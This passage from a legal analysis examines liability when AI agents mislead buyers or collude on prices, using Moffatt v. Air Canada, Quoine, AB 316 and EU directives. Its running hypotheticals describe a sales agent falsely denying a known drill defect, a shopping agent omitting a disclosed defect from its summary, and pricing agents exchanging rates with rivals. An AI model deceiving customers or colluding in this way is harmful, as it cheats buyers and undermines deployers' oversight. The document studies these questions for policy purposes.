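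The agent's answer matters more if the retailer has gone out of business, if the buyer is a company whose contract excludes claims about quality, or if an authority wants to impose a fine.

### Holding the deployer responsible

The best-known ruling on a business chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a web page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

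Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

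The decision still rests on fault, because negligent misrepresentation requires carelessness, along with a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, reasonable reliance and a loss. But Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and Rivers found the airline careless mainly because the chatbot contradicted the web page and customers had no reason to check one against the other. If other courts reason this way, a deployer that cannot show what care it took will be treated almost as if it were liable without fault.

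In an email to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms it never gave the tribunal. A company with test results and a copy of its contract might have more success arguing that it took reasonable care, though probably not that the chatbot is responsible for its own actions.

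UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, takes a similar view in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree how to attribute their systems' actions. If they have not, the law attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the drill case, these factors point mainly to the retailer.

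Attribution means that the answer "none" is treated as the retailer's own. Other law determines whether the retailer is liable and whether it has any claims against the vendor. Under Article 10, a firm cannot escape the consequences of breaking a rule merely because it used an automated system.

Countries can also adopt an article on unexpected actions. It stops the other party from relying on an agent's action if the deployer could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the deployer did not expect it. If the agent offered the £120 drill for £1.20, a builder who ordered 500 probably could not hold the retailer to that price. The customer who was told "none" would keep his claim, because he had no reason to think the answer would surprise the retailer.

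### Why agency law fits badly

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another, called the principal, under the principal's control. Frankfurt Kurnit expects American courts to apply agency law to software. A principal is bound by what it authorised the agent to do and by what outsiders reasonably believe it authorised. It is also bound if it ratifies an unauthorised act by knowingly accepting its benefit. The retailer put the agent on its website to answer questions, so customers could reasonably treat the answers as the retailer's own. If the retailer kept the money from later sales knowing how the agent had made them, a court might also find that it had ratified the false answers.

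These rules explain why the deployer is responsible, but the rest of agency law is harder to apply. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas a model trainer, a hosting company, an application developer and a user all shape what an AI agent does. The retailer cannot see the vendor's instruction or change the model's training, so it has only part of the control that the law expects a principal to have.

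A human agent also owes the principal loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and is personally liable to outsiders for fraud or negligence. If a shop assistant had lied about the battery, the customer could have sued both the assistant and the shop, and a court could have asked the assistant what she knew. Software has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, and a customer who dealt with it instead of the assistant could not sue it or call it as a witness.

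A court can sometimes avoid the problem by treating the vendor as the legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screened them for employers, on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. That theory relied on American discrimination statutes, which expressly cover an employer's agents. A buyer misled about a drill has no equivalent statute to use against the vendor.

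The buyer may have an agent too. Suppose the retailer's agent disclosed the battery problem to the customer's shopping agent, which left the problem out of its summary to the customer. The retailer would say that it had told the customer. Frankfurt Kurnit consider it unsettled whether a consumer has received notice, or given informed consent, when only an AI agent has read the text. The answer would determine whether the customer has a claim against the retailer or must pursue the company that supplied the shopping agent.

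### Whose knowledge counts

To claim fraud in England, the customer would have to show that somebody knew the answer was false or did not care whether it was true. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent made a false statement about a bungalow that he believed was true. The owner knew of the bungalow's defects but not of the statement. The Court of Appeal held that the buyer could not establish fraud by combining the two innocent people's states of mind. The drill case in May is similar, because the stock clerk knew about the battery but not about the AI agent's answers.

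The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) considered whose state of mind matters when programs make contracts with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded using a program. B2C2's programmer had set it to quote extreme prices when it lacked market data. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine left the exchange short of orders, and B2C2's program sold ether at about 250 times its market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next morning, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about.

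The majority held that a court should examine what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until it made the contract. The court should ask whether he knew that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept such a price and wrote the program to exploit this. The programmer had not done so, and the contracts were therefore valid. The court added that knowledge gained after the program was written also counts if the programmer, or the person running the program, leaves it running to take advantage of the mistake.

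One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. The answer seemed obvious to him because B2C2's programmer had emailed Quoine that morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

The majority's approach suits programs like those in the case, which always give the same output for the same input. A language model may not, and several people could count as its programmer. The developer's engineers, the vendor's staff and the retailer's manager each wrote or trained part of the system that answered "none", but nobody among them knew about both the defect and the false answers. The majority's point about later knowledge, however, applies easily to language models. The supervisor knew from June what the agent was telling customers, so a buyer in late June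 has a much better fraud claim than the buyer in May.

Mance's test would also help the May buyer, because any honest salesperson who had read the battery warning would have known that "none" was false. However, a court applying the test might treat a firm as dishonest when everyone who worked there was honest. Mance proposed the test for undoing trades, where each side returns what it received. It is better suited to refunds than to fraud, which carries a stigma and can lead to larger damages.

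UNCITRAL considered adding a rule to its model law on how to determine a firm's state of mind. One suggestion was to infer it from the design of the firm's system and the circumstances in which the firm used the system. UNCITRAL left the matter to judges because the legal requirements and situations vary so much.

### Negligence, contracts and insurance

The customer would struggle to sue the vendor or the developer. English courts seldom allow a negligence claim for purely financial loss against a company the victim never dealt with, unless that company took responsibility for the information the victim relied on. American courts have similar limits. If the battery had injured the customer, he would have a stronger case against whoever carelessly caused the injury.

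A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, which Frankfurt Kurnit say could involve choosing a vendor, testing and monitoring the agent, and responding to incidents. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that leaving out a precaution is careless if

cost of the precaution < chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a test on known defects would cost the retailer £3,000. Without it, the agent has a one in ten chance of misleading 560 customers, each of whom would need a £120 refund. The expected harm is 0.1 × 560 × £120, or £6,720, so the retailer should test. If the vendor serves 200 such shops, its instruction creates an expected harm of more than £1.3 million. A single test by the vendor would not cover every shop's products, but it could show that the instruction makes the agent deny defects.

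The companies can divide the loss by contract. Deployers ask vendors to indemnify them, while vendors cap their liability and require a person to supervise the agent. If the vendor's cap is £12,000 and the retailer has to refund 560 customers a total of £67,200, the retailer bears the remaining £55,200. The vendor might refuse to pay even the £12,000 if nobody at the retailer supervised the agent as the contract required. These terms bind the companies but not the customers or a regulator.

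The retailer would also struggle to recover money from the vendor outside the contract. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a company that compensates a victim can recover part of the money only from someone else who was liable to that victim for the same damage, and the vendor probably was not. A small shop therefore depends on terms that a large vendor wrote. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft standard clauses that businesses could use instead, but the European Law Institute had not approved the May draft.

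Insurance may cover some of what remains, but a deployer should check its policy for exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London sell separate cover for errors by AI tools. Policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and English law generally does not let a company pass on a fine for its own intentional or negligent breach of competition law.

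### California's rule against blaming the AI

California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and may present evidence that someone else was at fault.

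If the drill case arose in California, AB 316 would bar all three companies from arguing that the agent acted alone. The vendor could still argue that it could not have foreseen how its instruction would combine with the retailer's target, and the retailer could blame the vendor's instruction. The customer would have to prove negligence, misrepresentation or another existing claim, because AB 316 creates no new one. The law also does not define harm, so it is unclear whether purely financial loss counts.

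The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no case in which a defendant had won by blaming the AI. It cites *Moffatt* as an attempt, repeating a press report that attributes the words "separate legal entity" to the airline. In the decision, Rivers uses those words to describe the airline's argument. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The legislature clarified the exceptions in September 2025, and the final text largely resolves that objection.

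The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It will probably change few results, but it saves plaintiffs from arguing the point in each new case.

### What the European directives cover

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people harmed by AI who had to prove that a company was at fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, if a victim proved the company's fault and showed that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, the court could also have presumed that the fault caused the output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A shop's sales agent is not normally a high-risk system, so a buyer suing over its conduct usually could not have obtained evidence through these disclosure orders.

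The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which holds manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It covers software, including AI, so a vendor can count as a manufacturer and a developer as the maker of a component. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports that the EU had to correct the date in the original text, which was wrong by one day. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* listed Hungary's national law as complete in June 2026 but found the member states at "markedly different stages". Northern Ireland must also apply the new rules, unlike the rest of the UK, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*.

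The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) does not cover overcharges. Article 6 covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property other than the defective product; and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The recitals, which explain the directive's aims, state that pure economic loss does not by itself create liability. Only natural persons can claim, so a hotel chain that paid too much for supplies could not use the directive to recover its own loss.

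The directive doesn't cover the price of the drill either. If the battery caught fire and burned down the customer's shed, he could claim for the shed from the drill's maker. A claim against the agent's vendor would be harder, because the recitals also exclude mere information from the definition of a product. A court would have to decide whether the answer "none" showed a defect in the software or was just wrong information.

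People with purely financial losses have to rely on other law. EU consumers have rights against sellers of faulty goods and, since 2022, a right to remedies such as compensation for unfair commercial practices. A cartel's customers can claim the whole overcharge plus interest. EU law presumes that cartels cause harm, and each cartel member is normally liable for the full amount. But customers usually get nothing back if the agents only watched each other's public rates.

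### Strict liability, fault and shared liability

Supporters of strict liability would make the deployer compensate anyone its agent misleads, however careful the deployer was. The retailer chose the agent, profits from it and decides how many customers it serves, while the customer can't see its prompt or logs. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Steven Shavell made the economic argument that under a fault rule, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has little reason to limit a risky activity. If a well-tested agent still misleads one in 1,000 of 100,000 drill buyers, 100 people lose £120 each. A retailer that had to pay this £12,000 might send questions about defects to its staff instead.

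Supporters of a fault rule think it is unfair to make a company pay for a problem that no reasonable test would have found. Strict liability still rewards testing, since better agents lead to fewer claims, but beyond a certain point it works like an insurance premium that customers pay through higher prices. Small shops may find that premium hard to predict and stop using agents that mostly help their customers. However, a fault rule requires buyers to prove carelessness with evidence that the companies hold, and few people would do that over a £120 drill.

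Others want vendors and developers to share liability, because they control what the deployer can't. The vendor could protect the customers of every shop it supplies by deleting its instruction once. Cheong and colleagues call for legal frameworks that spread responsibility across the companies that build and run an agent.

A common method is joint liability, under which the victim can collect the whole sum from any liable company and the companies then divide it. If a court put 50% of the blame for the £67,200 on the retailer, 40% on the vendor and 10% on the developer, they would pay £33,600, £26,880 and £6,720. But if the retailer and the vendor went bankrupt, the developer would owe everything, even though it knew nothing about the drill. Developers could respond by refusing to supply small businesses or by raising prices for everyone. Making each company liable only for its own share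 would protect the developer, but the victim would lose the share of any company that couldn't pay.

The case for strict liability is strongest for compensating the deployer's own customers. Retailers already bear this kind of liability for faulty goods, and the loss is usually no more than the price and some foreseeable expenses. The case for shared liability is strongest where the vendor hides or locks the instruction that caused the harm. A regulator could accept both arguments without having to fine a company that did everything it reasonably could.

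### Control in place of intent

In *Will machines take the fall?*, the lawyers Mehra, Ramesh and Mishra see regulators in India moving from asking "Did you mean to collude?" to asking "Did you control the system that colluded?" On this view, a firm that deploys an agent is responsible for the outcome, even if the agent came from an outside vendor and the firm can't see how it works. They report that policymakers and academics repeatedly discussed this issue at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026. However, their article only recounts discussions, and India's ban on cartels still applies to agreements.

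A test of control is practical because an authority can establish who chose the agent, set its target and could have stopped it, and does not have to look for evidence of intent. The test also gives managers a reason to find out what their agent does.

Control can mean different things. A hotel that buys a pricing agent with locked instructions controls whether to use it, and perhaps the highest and lowest prices it can set, but not how it responds to rivals. If the power to switch the agent off counts as control, every deployer has it, and a liability test based on control excludes nobody. A deployer that does control its agent has not necessarily agreed anything with a rival.

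A columnist in the Indian newspaper Mint worries that the law may now reach too far. Nine years earlier, he predicted that algorithms would collude and that the law would be unable to deal with it. A hotel might forbid its agent to contact rivals, test it and read its messages every week, yet the agent could still exchange rates with a competitor's agent through a shared file that nobody thought to check. If a court treats the exchange as the hotel's own act, it may find that the hotel took part in a cartel for a week despite these precautions.

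Existing law gives the hotel some protection. In the EU and the UK, authorities can fine a firm for breaking competition law only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and American prosecutors must prove intent in criminal cases. In EU law, the hotel may also be safer if a vendor ran the agent, because it could cite *VM Remonts* to argue that it could not have foreseen the conduct. A hotel that built its own agent probably could not use this defence, because authorities treat the agent much like an employee. Companies might therefore outsource their agents to reduce their liability, even if outsourced agents behave no better.

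Legislators could give both hotels the same defence. Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company is liable if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar rule for agents would make the deployer liable for unlawful coordination unless it proved that it had tested, monitored and limited its agent properly. Requiring the firm to produce this evidence is fairer than making the authority guess what happened inside a vendor's system. However, companies might buy a certificate and a set of written policies instead of checking what their agents do.

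### Making the penalty large enough

A fine deters a firm that weighs costs against benefits if

chance of being caught × total penalty > gain from the conduct

Suppose collusion would earn a retailer £10 million and authorities catch one case in five. To deter it, the total penalty must exceed £10 million ÷ 0.2, or £50 million. In the UK, a fine for breaking competition law can't exceed 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover. If the retailer's turnover is £300 million, it can be fined at most £30 million. The table shows what the retailer can expect on average.

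| What the retailer pays if caught | Total | Expected cost | Expected profit from colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum UK fine | £30m | £6m | £4m |
| Fine and damages equal to its gain | £40m | £8m | £2m |
| Fine and three times those damages | £60m | £12m | −£2m |

Plaintiffs in antitrust cases can claim triple damages in the United States but not in Britain. Few firms receive the maximum fine, and many customers never claim damages, so the usual deterrent is weaker than the table suggests. Managers may still be more cautious than this calculation implies, because they also fear prison, disqualification and bad publicity.

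The result depends heavily on the chance of being caught. Bryant and Eckard (1991) studied American price-fixing cases and estimated that chance at 13% to 17% a year at most. At 15% a year, a cartel that lasts four years has a 48% chance of being caught. The penalty would then need to exceed only about £21 million, which is below the cap. But the estimate comes from conspiracies that authorities eventually found, and cartels run by AI agents may be easier or harder to detect.

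Raising the cap would allow fines large enough to bankrupt a firm, which could leave its customers with fewer sellers. Such fines would also make one firm pay for all the others that the authority failed to catch. Better detection avoids both problems. If record-keeping rules raised the chance of being caught from one in five to two in five, the necessary penalty would fall from £50 million to £25 million, and the existing cap would be high enough.

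Capping fines at a percentage of turnover works especially badly for vendors. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the EU's highest court confirmed that the Commission could fine a consultancy that had organised meetings and shared data for cartels in markets where it sold nothing. The fines came to €348,000. A vendor that pools rivals' data could be fined in the same way, but a 10% cap would limit the fine to £500,000 for a vendor with a turnover of £5 million, even if its software raised prices across a whole industry. Damages claims matter more for vendors because they are not capped, though a small vendor may be unable to pay them.

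A firm that never expected its agent to collude won't have weighed the gain from collusion against the penalty. The threat of a fine can still persuade the firm to pay for tests and monitoring, if they reduce its chance of being fined. A deployer could also deduct expected fines and refunds from the profit reported to its agent, a method that lowered prices in Garra's experiment.

### Remedies other than fines

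People who lost money can recover it through damages but not through fines, which go to the state. A £120 loss is too small for most people to sue over. In competition cases, British law allows one representative to claim for a whole group of customers, including people who have not signed up, but this procedure does not cover ordinary consumer claims. In the drill case, it would be more practical for the CMA to use its consumer powers to require refunds. The retailer's logs should identify most of the 560 buyers.

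Orders about future conduct can deal with the cause. An authority could forbid an agent to use rivals' confidential data, as RealPage's settlement largely does, or require the retailer to show known defects beside the price. Such an order should state the required result and how it will be tested, because deleting one sentence from a prompt would do little if the next version of the model hid defects without it.

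An authority can also ban a company from using the software. In 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. A similar ban could apply to a pricing agent that had repeatedly coordinated with rivals. This would be severe for a company that has replaced its pricing staff, and it may achieve little if the company can install a different agent running on the same model. The authority could instead suspend the agent until it passes an independent test.

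Penalties for individuals are harder for a company to treat as a business expense. In the United States, people convicted of price fixing face up to ten years in prison. In the UK, a court can disqualify a director for up to 15 years if the company broke competition law and the director contributed to the breach, had reason to suspect it and did nothing, or ought to have known about it. After the poster cartel, Trod's managing director, Daniel Aston, agreed to a five-year disqualification.

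The "ought to have known" standard may matter most for AI agents, because it can cover a director who never asked how a pricing agent worked. But directors should not be disqualified merely because their company used software that later went wrong. A director who ordered tests and read the results has a good defense, while one who ignored a compliance officer's warning does not. In the drill case, a junior supervisor may have lacked the authority to stop the agent or feared losing sales. The company should first have to explain who received her reports and whether she could have acted on them.
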